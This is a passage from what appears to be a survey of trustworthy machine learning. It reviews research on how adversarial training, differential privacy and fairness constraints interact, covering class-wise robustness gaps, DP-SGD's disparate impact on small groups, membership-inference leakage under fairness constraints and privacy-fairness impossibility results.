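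Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for the slow progress. Starting from random noise, they generated images that a network assigns to a given class, such as cat, with over 90% confidence. They then estimated the dimension of this set of images, meaning the number of independent directions in which they vary. It was about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one class. If almost every direction leads to an image that the network classifies as a cat, then a picture of a truck is always close to such an image. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where the dimension was lower, but even the most robust networks had a far higher dimension than real photographs. The evidence is a correlation and a simplified geometric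 model, so it does not establish that reducing the dimension would make a network robust, or how that would affect its clean accuracy.

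## Does adversarial training protect some classes less than others?

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary and with adversarial training, then counted the errors in each class. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so a shortage of examples cannot explain differences in errors between classes.

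| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Robust error, ordinary training | Robust error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 100% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 100% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 100% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 100% | 34.3% |
| All ten classes | about 7% | 15.5% | 100% | 56.4% |

In Xu and colleagues' paper, adversarial training reduced robust error by 66 percentage points for cars but only 17 for cats. Under attack, the error rate for cats is 48 points higher than for cars, and 29 of those points come from the network misclassifying more cats than cars even without an attack. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the clean error for cats as 32.8% and the robust error as 82.4%.

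The ordinary network already made about six times as many errors on cats as on cars, and adversarial training roughly tripled the errors on both. The gap between their error rates grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points, while the ratio stayed almost the same. Adversarial training may just make the network worse overall, with weak classes losing the most accuracy because they had the most errors to begin with. Xu and colleagues considered this objection and constructed an example, described below, in which the gap widens although average accuracy hardly changes.

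In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared how well networks did on different classes in six datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. Networks of different designs tended to do badly on the same classes, especially on photographs, and changing the optimizer or the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained network had much the same strong and weak classes as an ordinary one, but the gaps between them were larger. This suggests that the data largely determines which classes are weak and that adversarial training amplifies the differences. The weakest class can also depend on how the images are disturbed. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network did worst on cats under attack, but worst on dogs under frost and pixelation.

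### Do more robust models have larger gaps?

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) examined 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. It used each model's confidence to calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the size of change needed to fool the model, then averaged this score within each class. Cats had the lowest score in 13 models and dogs in the other four. On ImageNet, two of the five models tested had a score of zero, to three decimals, for at least one class.

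Shah and colleagues also found that models with higher average scores had larger gaps between their best and worst classes. They interpret this as a tension between robustness and fairness, but their data can be read more favourably. Inequality relative to the average, measured by the Gini coefficient, is lower in the five CIFAR-10 models with the highest average scores (0.11 to 0.14) than in the other twelve (0.18 to 0.33). The weakest class in each of those five models also scores higher than the weakest class in any of the others. Cats, for example, fall further behind cars in the more robust models but are still better protected than in the less robust ones.

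### Why the boundary moves

The proof by Xu and colleagues concerns two equally common classes with bell-shaped distributions, one compact and one spread out. In a one-feature version, the compact class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the spread-out class has mean +2 and standard deviation 2. The classifier assigns everything above a cut-off to the spread-out class. An attacker can move any example by 0.5.

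| Cut-off chosen to | Position | Clean error, compact / spread-out | Average clean error | Robust error, compact / spread-out | Average robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimize clean error | −0.34 | 4.9% / 12.1% | 8.5% | 12.3% / 17.9% | 15.1% |
| minimize robust error | −0.08 | 2.8% / 14.9% | 8.8% | 7.8% / 21.5% | 14.6% |
| equalize clean error | −0.67 | 9.1% / 9.1% | 9.1% | 20.2% / 13.9% | 17.1% |

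The attacker can push 7.4% of the compact class across the first cut-off but only 5.8% of the spread-out class, because the compact class's density rises faster on its side. Moving the cut-off away from the compact class therefore prevents more errors under attack than it causes. Average clean accuracy falls by only 0.3 points, but the gap between the classes grows from about 7 points to 12. Xu and colleagues proved that in this setting the robust classifier always has lower clean error than the ordinary classifier on the easier class and higher clean error on the harder class.

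In real images, a class's closeness to other classes matters as well as its spread. Benz and colleagues found that networks mistake cats for dogs about as often as dogs for cats. In CIFAR-100, which sorts its classes into 20 families, a network often confused classes within the "people" family but almost never mistook a person for a reptile. *DAFA* (2024) links a class's robust accuracy to its average distance from the other classes, and concludes that moving a weak class's boundary with nearby classes helps it more than moving its boundary with distant ones.

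Adversarial training may protect similar classes less because it tries to keep the boundary at least the attack limit away from every training example, and similar classes leave little room for a margin on both sides. This crowding probably comes from the features that networks learn, since Yang and colleagues showed that CIFAR-10 images are far enough apart in their pixels for both margins. A network can tell cars from cats by large differences that survive an attack, but it may need faint details to tell cats from dogs.

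### When fairness makes a model easier to attack

The third row of the table shows the opposite intervention, in which a developer equalizes the errors of the two classes. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied training that adds a fairness penalty to the loss:

$$\min_\theta\; L_\theta(D) + \gamma \sum_a \big|L_\theta(D_a) - L_\theta(D)\big|$$

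Here $L_\theta(D)$ is the average loss on all the data, $L_\theta(D_a)$ is the average loss on group $a$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Tran and colleagues proved that when the groups are two classes like those above, the fair and robust cut-offs lie on opposite sides of the ordinary one. Raising $\gamma$ moves the cut-off steadily towards the compact class until the errors are equal. The fair cut-off has the smallest average distance to the examples of any cut-off between the two centres, which makes it easier to attack.

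In the example, equalizing clean errors raises the average robust error from 15.1% to 17.1%. The compact class's robust error rises from 12.3% to 20.2%, while the class that the fairness method was meant to help becomes more robust. But the groups in this proof are equally large, and the result may differ for small groups. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) cites work in which fairness methods made under-represented groups easier to attack by giving them more influence over the model.

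Tran and colleagues also tested neural networks on photographs of faces, clothing and the CIFAR-10 objects. On the faces, the penalty narrowed the accuracy gaps between ethnic groups and reduced the estimated average distance to the boundary. They could not compute that distance exactly for a neural network, so they used the difference between its two highest output probabilities, which also falls when a network becomes less confident. Their main attack was a fast single-step method, much weaker than AutoAttack. The proof shows that the conflict is unavoidable in its simple setting, but its size in real models is less certain from these experiments.

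### Gaps between groups of people

Most of this evidence concerns classes, such as cats and cars, but a group of people usually includes members of more than one class. In the lender's data, the classes are borrowers who repay and borrowers who default, and both contain younger and older people. A credit model could be equally robust for the two classes and still be easier to fool about younger applicants.

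Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, measured robustness by group in networks that predict a person's age band from a photograph, a task they call flawed. For each group, they calculated the share of faces that a network classified correctly and that lay more than a given distance from the decision boundary. The share at each distance is the group's robust accuracy against attacks limited to that distance. They made upper estimates of the distances with attacks that search for the smallest successful change, and lower estimates with a method that averages the network's answers over noisy copies of a picture and calculates how much the picture can be altered before the answer could change.

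All the networks were less robust on faces labelled Black than on the rest, and more robust on faces labelled Asian. The classes in this task are age bands, and the networks were less robust on people aged 40 to 60. For some other bands, such as 15 to 25, the direction of the gap varied between networks, so the gaps depend on the model as well as the data. Networks pretrained on ImageNet already had some of these gaps after one pass through the face photographs.

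Nanda and colleagues checked the estimates on a simple model whose distances they could compute exactly. Across 151 groups and classes, the attack-based estimates got the direction of the gap right in 125 cases and the noise-based estimates in 101. Because all the networks had ordinary training, the results show that some groups are easier to attack without any protection, but not whether adversarial training would widen these gaps. Xu and colleagues warn that a robust face-identification system might protect ethnic groups unequally, but their experiments covered only objects and house numbers.

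*Adversarial Robustness of VAEs across Intersectional Subgroups* (2024) extends the evidence to autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and rebuild it. Attacks affected pictures of women more than those of men, and pictures of older people more than those of younger people. A setting that forces stronger compression made all four combinations of age and sex more robust, but doubling the setting removed the benefit. *FairSAM* (2025) reports that few methods for handling accidental damage to images, such as noise or blur, address fairness between groups.

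An attacker can also target fairness directly. Lazzaro, Cinà and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in vision-language text-to-image retrieval*, added a few altered pictures to the database behind an image search system to make a search for a female chief executive, for example, return men. The attack increased demographic bias even in models that other researchers had adjusted to reduce it, and JPEG compression was only a partial defence.

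### What the remedies gain and cost

The simplest remedy is to give errors on weak classes more weight during training. After each pass through the data, Benz and colleagues raised the weight of every class with below-average accuracy and lowered the weights of the others. In an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this raised robust accuracy on cats by about 7 points, but the average fell from 48.8% to 40.2%. They also tried favouring one class heavily, as a developer of self-driving cars might do for pedestrians. Giving cats a weight of 100 in ordinary training raised accuracy on cats from 83.7% to 97.0% but lowered overall accuracy from 92.9% to 60.9%.

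Xu and colleagues added a second tool, a larger attack limit during training for classes with a high boundary error (errors that appear only under attack). When they increased the weight on the boundary error of one class, deer, its boundary error fell but its clean error rose. A larger attack limit reduced the boundary error without raising the clean error. Using both tools raised the worst class's robust accuracy from 17.3% to 30.5% and the average from 43.6% to 47.3%.

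The combined method lost no average robustness compared with standard adversarial training, but it did lose some compared with TRADES at its stronger setting, which Xu and colleagues also tested. That version of TRADES reached a robust accuracy of 50.7% on average and 22.4% on the worst class. The combined method was 8 points higher on the worst class and 3 points lower on average. On the house numbers, it came within a point of the stronger TRADES on average and raised the worst class from 23.4% to 36.0%, so the loss in average robustness depends on the data.

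Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, train for the worst class directly:

$$\min_f\; \max_{k \in \{0, 1, \dots, K\}} \mathcal{R}^{\text{rob}}_k(f)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}^{\text{rob}}_k$ is the expected loss on class $k$ under attack, and $k = 0$ stands for the average over all classes. After each pass, the method measures each class's loss on held-out data and sets its weight in proportion to $\exp(\eta \times \text{sum of the class's past losses})$, so classes whose loss stays high count for more. Li and Liu compared this method with the earlier remedies using the same small network on CIFAR-10, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

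| Training method | Clean accuracy, average / worst class | Robust accuracy, average / worst class |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no remedy | 82.1% / 64.6% | 48.6% / 21.7% |
| Class reweighting (Xu and colleagues) | 81.8% / 69.2% | 46.1% / 25.4% |
| Reweighting and class-specific attack limits (Xu and colleagues) | 80.7% / 71.4% | 45.9% / 26.1% |
| Class reweighting (Benz and colleagues) | 76.3% / 67.1% | 40.3% / 29.2% |
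| Worst-class training (Li and Liu) | 81.0% / 69.5% | 46.0% / 30.1% |

Worst-class training gained 8.4 points on the worst class and lost 2.6 points of average robust accuracy, the best tradeoff of the four. Raising $\eta$ from 0.1, the value in the table, to 0.5 added only one more point for the worst class and lowered the average by another two.

The reweighting method of Benz and colleagues was the fairest in this comparison as measured by variance between classes, but mostly because it lowered accuracy on the strong classes. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), which describes a newer remedy, therefore divides the standard deviation between classes by the average robust accuracy. On larger datasets, it also reports robust accuracy for the worst tenth of classes instead of the single worst class. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images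 per class, and the worst class under TRADES in Li and Liu's tests had a robust accuracy of 1%, or one image.

Other methods from 2025 adjust the mix of classes during training or penalize the way a model confuses classes under attack. Shah and colleagues point out that all of these require retraining, but their score can be computed for a trained model without running any attacks. When they subtracted half the gap between each model's best and worst classes from its average score, the CIFAR-10 model with the largest gap fell from second to fifth in the ranking.

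## Can a model be both private and fair?

Models trained with DP-SGD, a differentially private method that clips each record's gradient and adds noise, are usually less accurate than ordinary ones, and some groups lose much more accuracy than others. Adversarial training also affects groups unevenly. Conversely, methods that even out a model's errors between groups can make it easier for an attacker to tell whose records were in the training data.

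### Which groups lose accuracy

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained networks with and without DP-SGD on data in which some groups had far fewer examples than others. They aimed for an $\varepsilon$ below 10 and set $\delta$ to $10^{-6}$.

| Task | Large group | Small group | $\varepsilon$ | Effect of DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
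| Gender from photographs | 29,500 lighter-skinned faces | 500 darker-skinned faces | below 10 (target) | Larger loss on darker-skinned faces |
| Sentiment of tweets | 60,000 in Standard American English | 1,000 in African-American English | 3.87 and 8.99 | Large group still almost perfect, much larger loss on small group |
| Type of animal or plant | 20,574 birds | 1,119 ray-finned fishes | 4.67 | Almost no loss on large classes, significant loss on small ones |
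| Handwritten digits | About 6,000 of each other digit | 500 images of the digit 8 | 6.23 | 2s: 99% to 98%; 8s: 97% to 77% |

On the digits, private training lowered accuracy by one point for the 2s and 20 points for the 8s. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried other noise levels that kept $\varepsilon$ below 10, and the gap between the two digits was always at least 20 points, compared with under 3 points after ordinary training.

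The tweet result comes from an artificial setup. Private models could not match the ordinary one after two days of training, so the experimenters made the task easier by adding an emoji to 90% of the tweets. The emoji revealed both the sentiment and the dialect, but the small group still lost accuracy.

The private model's accuracy on a group depended on more than the group's size. It did well on reptiles, for example, although they were fairly rare in the nature photographs. In a further test on 60,000 faces, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured how accurately a network guessed age for 72 combinations of age, gender and skin colour. The combinations on which the ordinary network did worst tended to lose the most accuracy under private training.

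### Clipping and noise

Suppose a training batch holds 90 majority records and 10 minority records, and the two groups' gradients move a parameter in opposite directions. Each majority gradient has size 0.5 because the model already fits the majority well, while each minority gradient has size 5 because the model fits the minority badly. The majority gradients total $90 \times 0.5 = 45$ and the minority gradients total $10 \times 5 = 50$, so an ordinary training step moves the parameter slightly in the minority's direction.

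Clipping every gradient to a maximum size of 1 leaves the majority's gradients unchanged and shrinks the minority's to 1, so the totals become 45 against 10. The parameter moves in the majority's direction, and predictions get worse for the minority, which the model already served badly.

The damage from one step is easy to estimate. If $g_a$ is the average gradient of group $a$, $g$ the average over the whole batch before clipping and $\bar g$ the average after it, then for a small learning rate $\lambda$ clipping adds about

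$$\lambda\,\langle g_a,\; g - \bar g \rangle$$

to the group's loss. Counting the minority's direction as positive, the batch average is $5/100 = 0.05$ before clipping and $-35/100 = -0.35$ after it, a difference of 0.40. The minority's loss ends up $5 \times 0.40 = 2$ units of $\lambda$ higher than it would have been without clipping, and the majority's ends up $0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.2$ units lower.

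*Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two errors in the clipped batch gradient, which can have the wrong length or point in the wrong direction. A step of the wrong length still goes towards lower loss, and a different learning rate can make up for it. A step in the wrong direction can raise the loss, and the error builds up over training because clipping keeps shrinking the gradients of the same groups. To compare the two errors, the researchers trained digit classifiers without noise on data with too few 8s, introducing one error at a time. The network classified 99.0% of 2s and 93.5% of 8s correctly with only the length error, compared with 96.8% and 84.1% with only the direction error.

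Noise harms small groups because it is the same size however few records a group has. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's digit experiment, a batch of 256 images contained on average two or three 8s and about 28 of the 2s. Clipping each image's gradient to a norm of 1 limits the 8s' total contribution to the sum of gradients to about 2.3, and the 2s' to about 28. The noise added to that sum has a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction, so it can easily hide much of the 8s' contribution but little of the 2s'.

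Accuracy on the 8s stayed at 93% with either clipping or noise alone, but fell to 77% with both. Unclipped gradients from the 8s were large enough to outweigh the noise, and when there was no noise, even clipped gradients could adjust parts of the network that the other digits did not use. This fits badly with the view of Esipova and colleagues that noise matters less because its errors tend to cancel out over training. The errors may cancel out for a group that strongly influences every update, but clipping prevents a small, badly fitted group from having that influence.

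### How much of the gap better training removes

Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, repeated the digit experiment with the same network size, batch size, clipping limit and noise level, but with a learning rate of 0.01 instead of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's 0.05. Accuracy on the 8s fell to 25%, compared with 77% in the earlier experiment, at almost the same $\varepsilon$. The two programs may have differed in other ways, but an accuracy gap that can vary by 50 points at a fixed level of privacy depends heavily on tuning.

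The clipping limit matters just as much. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each private model lost relative to ordinary training, all at $\varepsilon = 6.55$.

| Clipping limit | All digits | 2s | 8s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for everyone | 10.8 | 7.1 | 68.1 |
| 2 for everyone | 5.9 | 4.3 | 32.9 |
| 3 for everyone | 3.9 | 2.3 | 20.1 |
| 5 for everyone | 2.4 | 1.5 | 11.0 |
| Separate limit for each digit | 2.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |

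The last row is the remedy that Xu, Du and Wu propose. At each step, their method counts how many gradients in each group exceed a base limit $C_0$, adds noise to the counts to keep them private, and sets the limit for group $k$ to

$$C_k = C_0\left(1 + \frac{\text{share of group } k \text{ above } C_0}{\text{share of the whole batch above } C_0}\right).$$

In the example with 90 majority and 10 minority records, every minority gradient exceeds 1 and no majority gradient does, so the share of gradients over the limit is 100% for the minority, 0% for the majority and 10% for the batch. The minority's limit rises to 11 and the majority's stays at 1. No gradients are clipped any more, and the totals return to 45 against 50.

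This remedy requires more noise, because the program has to scale the noise to the largest clipping limit to keep the privacy guarantee. In this example, that makes the noise 11 times larger. On the digits, the largest limit stayed close to 3, so the increase was moderate. The remedy also makes privacy unequal, because majority records, clipped at 1 but covered by noise scaled for 11, get stronger protection than minority records, which get only the promised $\varepsilon$.

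Another way to keep the direction right is to shrink every gradient in the batch by the same factor. In the example, dividing by 5 leaves the minority ahead by 10 to 9, and no gradient exceeds 1. But the net pull is only 1, and the noise is as large as before. Esipova and colleagues report that a version of DP-SGD that keeps gradients aligned reduced the performance lost to privacy for every group and narrowed the differences between groups. Unlike separate limits, it does not require the developer to know which group each person belongs to, information that a lender may not have or may not be allowed to use.

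Weighting records by group size is not a reliable fix. On the digits, it equalized the losses at 15 points for both the 2s and the 8s. It did not help on census data, because the smaller group did not always lose more. Xu, Du and Wu trained a logistic regression on Adult, a census dataset for predicting high incomes, with 30,527 men and 14,695 women. At $\varepsilon = 3.1$, men lost 7.4 points and women 2.8. In a Dutch census dataset with equal numbers of each, men lost 15.3 points and women 4.7. When they kept only 10,000 women and 30,000 men, women lost 24.0 points and men 8.6. They explain all these results by the size of the gradients, saying that the group with larger gradients loses more and that being rare is only one cause of large gradients.

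The Adult result also has a more mundane explanation. The private model was 69% accurate on men and 88% on women, about what a model would achieve by predicting a low income for everyone. Accuracy fell more for men because more of them had high incomes, which the model could almost never recognize after private training.

Other experiments on Adult suggest that this was a failure of training more than an effect of privacy. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 85.0% accuracy with ordinary training and 84.9% with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 10$, and 89.75% and 89.74% on data about law students. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) reproduces results by Pannekoek and Spigler for a small network at the much stricter $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Accuracy was 84.1% without DP and 84.0% with it, and the difference between groups in the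 share of people who got the favourable prediction went from 0.131 to 0.136, well within the variation between runs. These numbers do not support Watson's statement that privacy made the model less fair.

More data should also help by making the noise relatively smaller. Suppose the lender collects ten times as many records and uses batches ten times as large. Each record is as likely as before to be in a batch, so the same noise gives the same $\varepsilon$ over the same number of steps, while a small group's contribution to the sum can be ten times larger. But clipping would distort the balance between groups as much as before. If it turns 45 against 50 into 45 against 10, it would turn 450 against 500 into 450 against 100.

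Pretraining on public data did not remove the gap in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's 2019 experiments. Their face and nature networks were pretrained on ImageNet, but small groups still lost more accuracy. Training that targets the worst-served group may work better with DP. *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* compares ordinary training with group-robust training, which minimizes the loss of the worst-off group, on four tasks, and according to *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026), DP sometimes narrowed the gaps under group-robust training.

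### When fairness makes a model leak more

In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, Chang and Shokri (2020) tested whether fairness constraints weaken privacy. They trained models under a constraint that enforces equalized odds (equal error rates across groups for each true label). Then they ran a membership attack on each subgroup, a combination of group and label such as "younger borrowers who defaulted". The attack flagged records with low loss as training members, using a separate threshold for each subgroup.

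The first dataset was artificial, with 2,500 records, half of them used for training. A fifth of the people belonged to the minority group, and only a tenth of those had the negative label, so the smallest subgroup had about 25 training records. An ordinary network did badly on that subgroup.

| Smallest subgroup | Ordinary training | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training records | 47.8% | 81.2% |
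| Accuracy on new records | 41.6% | 53.8% |
| Accuracy of the membership attack | 60.7% | 68.3% |

The constraint raised accuracy by 33 points on the training records and by 12 on new ones. The network had only 25 examples and met the constraint largely by memorizing them. This lowered its loss on those examples, which exposed them to the attack. For the other three subgroups, the attack's accuracy changed by little more than one point.

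The starting figure of 60.7% is weak evidence on its own, because Chang and Shokri chose the threshold that best separated each subgroup's members from outsiders. With only 25 members and 25 outsiders, choosing the threshold this way makes even a useless attack look about 58% accurate. The rise is better evidence because it also occurred with one threshold for the whole dataset, where the attack's accuracy on the smallest subgroup went from 52.9% to 60.8%.

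Chang and Shokri then trained decision trees on real data about bank customers, criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset) and law students. The next table covers the subgroup they call unprivileged, for which the ordinary model did worse than for people with the same label in the other group.

| Data, grouped by | Unprivileged subgroup's share of records | Attack accuracy, ordinary tree | Attack accuracy, fair tree | Rise, in points | Largest rise in another subgroup |
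|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers, age | 12.0% | 61.1% | 64.4% | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| Defendants, race | 15.6% | 61.1% | 64.8% | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Defendants, gender | 39.9% | 56.9% | 59.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Law students, race | 2.7% | 71.1% | 81.8% | 10.7 | 1.9 |
| Law students, gender | 2.5% | 72.4% | 78.8% | 6.4 | 5.3 |

Leakage rose for the unprivileged subgroup in all five cases, and in three it rose more than for any other subgroup. Among the bank customers, the largest rise was in the smallest subgroup, which made up 0.7% of the records. The term "unprivileged" can mislead. In the data on law students by race, the unprivileged subgroup belongs to the larger racial group and is called unprivileged only because the tree misclassified most of its members.

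That case also shows that the constraint can make an attack much more accurate while barely improving the model's accuracy on new data. It raised the tree's accuracy on the subgroup's training records from 43.4% to 54.3%, but on new students only from 10.8% to 11.8%. The attack became almost 11 points more accurate.

Chang and Shokri found no such loss of privacy in some of their tests. A method that adjusts a finished model's decisions met the fairness constraint by making the model worse for the better-served subgroup, whose training accuracy fell from 86% to 48%. The attack's accuracy on the smallest subgroup also fell, from 63.9% to 55.0%. Equalizing errors only among people with the positive label did not raise leakage for the smallest subgroup, since its members have the negative label. With trees only five levels deep, which cannot memorize much, leakage on the law data rose by two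 points for one small subgroup and fell by one for another. With trees 15 levels deep, it rose from 87.4% to 95.5% for the unprivileged subgroup.

### What the 2026 audit found

Suleymanov and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on ten dataset variants, one of them artificial. The five fairness methods were adding synthetic records, editing features that reveal group membership, reweighting records, constraining training much as Chang and Shokri did, and adjusting the model's decisions afterwards. They applied these to decision trees, random forests (which combine many trees) and neural networks, and ran three membership attacks on each subgroup, including a version of LiRA, which compares models trained with and without a record.

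The fairness methods did not always increase leakage. Constrained training reduced it more than any other method in random forests but did poorly in single trees and neural networks. Reweighting and synthetic records reduced it a little in the simpler models. Editing features sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it. Adjusting the model's decisions afterwards cut the attacks' success rate to about 50%, the level of guessing, but it also greatly reduced accuracy. On the artificial data, the tree's accuracy on people with the unfavourable label fell from 34% to 5% in one group and from 88% to 5% in the other, so the model gave nearly everyone the favourable answer.

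The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Chang and Shokri tested neural networks and single trees, mostly with constrained training, and this combination also did poorly in the audit. The audit's large reductions in leakage came from random forests, which Chang and Shokri did not test. Both studies also found less leakage when a method adjusted decisions after training. The outcome seems to depend on how a method reaches equal error rates. Fitting a few difficult records more closely makes those records easier to detect, but a model can also equalize error rates by doing worse on the other group or by using a better general pattern, which need not expose them.

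Suleymanov and colleagues also trained private versions of the models. DP lowered the attacks' accuracy to within two points of guessing for most subgroups, whatever the fairness method. Its effect on the models' own accuracy varied much more across subgroups. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in points, from replacing an ordinary random forest with a private one, with no fairness method. An asterisk marks subgroups on which the private forest was right less than 5% of the time.

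| Data, grouped by | Unprivileged, unfavourable label | Privileged, unfavourable label | Unprivileged, favourable label | Privileged, favourable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers, age | +14.0 | +3.4 | −55.5* | −42.6* |
| Medical survey, race | +3.3 | +6.5 | −31.7* | −38.5* |
| Defendants, race | +11.6 | +9.5 | −34.8 | −28.1 |
| Artificial data | −23.8 | +6.1 | +3.9 | −4.0 |

In the worst cases, the private forest was right less than 5% of the time on a yes-or-no question, which is far worse than the near-random accuracy the audit describes. This means the forest gave nearly everyone the same answer. Only about 13% of the bank customers had the favourable label, so a model that always predicts the unfavourable one is right about most people and wrong about everyone with the favourable label. Those customers made up the two subgroups with the lowest accuracy, one from the privileged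 group and one from the unprivileged group.

A lender could easily mistake a model that refuses every applicant for a fair one, because it refuses both groups at the same rate and so satisfies equalized odds and demographic parity perfectly. Suleymanov and colleagues found that most fairness measures improved under differential privacy, but warn that the improvement often came from a general loss of accuracy.

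Private random forests have no gradients to clip, so the collapse must come from the noise or from how the private version builds its trees. DP-SGD sometimes produced similar collapses in neural networks. On the bank data, it lowered a plain network's accuracy on the two favourable subgroups by 49 and 44 points. When the features were edited to reveal less about age, DP-SGD raised accuracy on the same subgroups by 11 and 14 points. On the law data, it changed nothing for any subgroup, because the ordinary network was already right about fewer than 5% of the students with the unfavourable label.

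### Unequal protection

A model can leak more about some groups than others even when nobody has tried to make it fair. In all of Suleymanov and colleagues' experiments, the smallest subgroups tended to be the most exposed. They explain this with a simplified calculation. If the patterns in one group are largely unrelated to those in the others, removing one of its $n_k$ records changes the model's output on that record by an amount proportional to $1/n_k$. The change is therefore about a hundred times larger for a group of 50 records than for a group of 5,000. Part of the measured difference may be an artefact, though, because two of the three attacks have thresholds set on the same records they are testing, which inflates their accuracy most for small groups.

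DP sets the same upper limit on leakage for everyone, but actual leakage below that limit can differ. When defendants were grouped by race, a private forest protected the smallest subgroup least. At $\varepsilon = 5$, the attack stayed more than two points above guessing for that subgroup under all five training set-ups (four with fairness methods and one without), while it was within two points of guessing for the other three subgroups. The private forest also lowered accuracy for the smallest subgroup by 28 to 45 points.

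Yang, Huang and colleagues measured the gap in leakage between the most and least exposed groups. They trained many pairs of models with different records left out and set a separate attack threshold for each record. They define leakage as twice the attack's accuracy minus one, so random guessing scores zero. On handwritten digits, with each digit as a group, the gap was 4.9 points after ordinary training and 3.5 after DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 10$. With weaker attacks, the gap was slightly larger under DP-SGD than under ordinary training, so a developer who used them would have concluded that DP made protection less equal.

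They then found that groups with larger gradients leak more, and lowered the clipping limit for those groups. This narrowed the gap to 2.9 points on the digits and from 1.2 to 0.7 on photographs of faces, but reduced accuracy by about two points on both. On Adult and the law data, it narrowed the gap with almost no loss of accuracy.

To reduce unequal accuracy, Xu, Du and Wu raise the clipping limit for groups with large gradients so that the model can learn from them. To make privacy protection more equal, Yang, Huang and colleagues lower the limit for such groups so that the model remembers less about them. They report that their method did not make predictions less fair than DP-SGD had, but it did not repair the existing unfairness. A developer cannot get both equal accuracy and equal protection by adjusting this limit alone.

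### What the impossibility result rules out

These experiments leave open whether some better algorithm could be private, fair and accurate at once. In *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) argued that in some cases none can, because DP can rule out exactly equal error rates between groups even if the algorithm knows the population exactly. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in the proof, where the classifier that was supposed to be unfair satisfies the fairness condition. Agarwal then proved a stronger statement with a different proof. If a learning algorithm satisfies pure DP, with any finite $\varepsilon$, and is guaranteed to produce an approximately fair classifier for every possible population, then it can only produce constant classifiers, which give everyone the same answer.

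The proof uses the fact that, under pure DP, changing one record can lower the probability of producing a given classifier by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a positive probability can never become zero. Changing records one at a time can turn any dataset into any other, so a classifier that the algorithm might produce from one dataset is one it might produce from every dataset. The guarantee therefore requires that classifier to be fair for every population.

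No classifier that makes different decisions for different people can meet that demand. A credit model of this kind must refuse some applicant in one group and approve some applicant in the other. A population could consist entirely of people like these two, with nearly all those it refuses being people who would have repaid and nearly all those it approves being people who will default. Among people who would repay, the model would then approve nobody from the first group and everybody from the second.

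The theorem's proof requires $\delta = 0$. With any positive $\delta$, a classifier with a tiny probability on one dataset can have zero probability on the next, and the proof fails. DP-SGD always has a positive $\delta$, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The theorem also requires fairness to hold with certainty. For 1,000 records and $\varepsilon = 1$, the chain in the proof only shows that an unfair classifier has at least $e^{-1000}$ (about $10^{-434}$) times the probability it has on the dataset where it was fair. That bound is too small to matter to a lender. Cummings and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm that is private, approximately fair with high probability, and still classifies well. The theorem covers algorithms that must be fair for every conceivable population, including the unusual one used in the proof. Agarwal leaves open whether a similar result holds for more realistic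 populations.

*Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski et al., 2019) presents two algorithms with a positive $\delta$ that aim for equalized odds. The tradeoff with accuracy is milder if the model may use a person's group when making the decision, which a lender may be forbidden to do. The privacy guarantee is also narrower than usual because, as Chang and Shokri point out, it protects the sensitive attribute, such as race, but not the fact that a person was in the data.

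Rare groups remain difficult even with these relaxations. *How unfair is private learning?* (Sanyal, Hu and Yang, 2022) proves that when data contains many small subpopulations, an algorithm that is both private and accurate overall must do badly on the small ones. It also shows that giving up some overall accuracy can bring good fairness under strict privacy.

Watson reproduces results from Pannekoek and Spigler that include a network trained to be both private and fair. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it had 83.0% accuracy on Adult, against 84.1% for the ordinary network, and it cut the difference between groups in the rate of favourable predictions from 0.131 to 0.048. A private and fair logistic regression at the same $\varepsilon$ had a smaller difference, 0.003, but its accuracy was 74.9%, about the same as a constant classifier's.

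## Does a robust model leak more about its training data?

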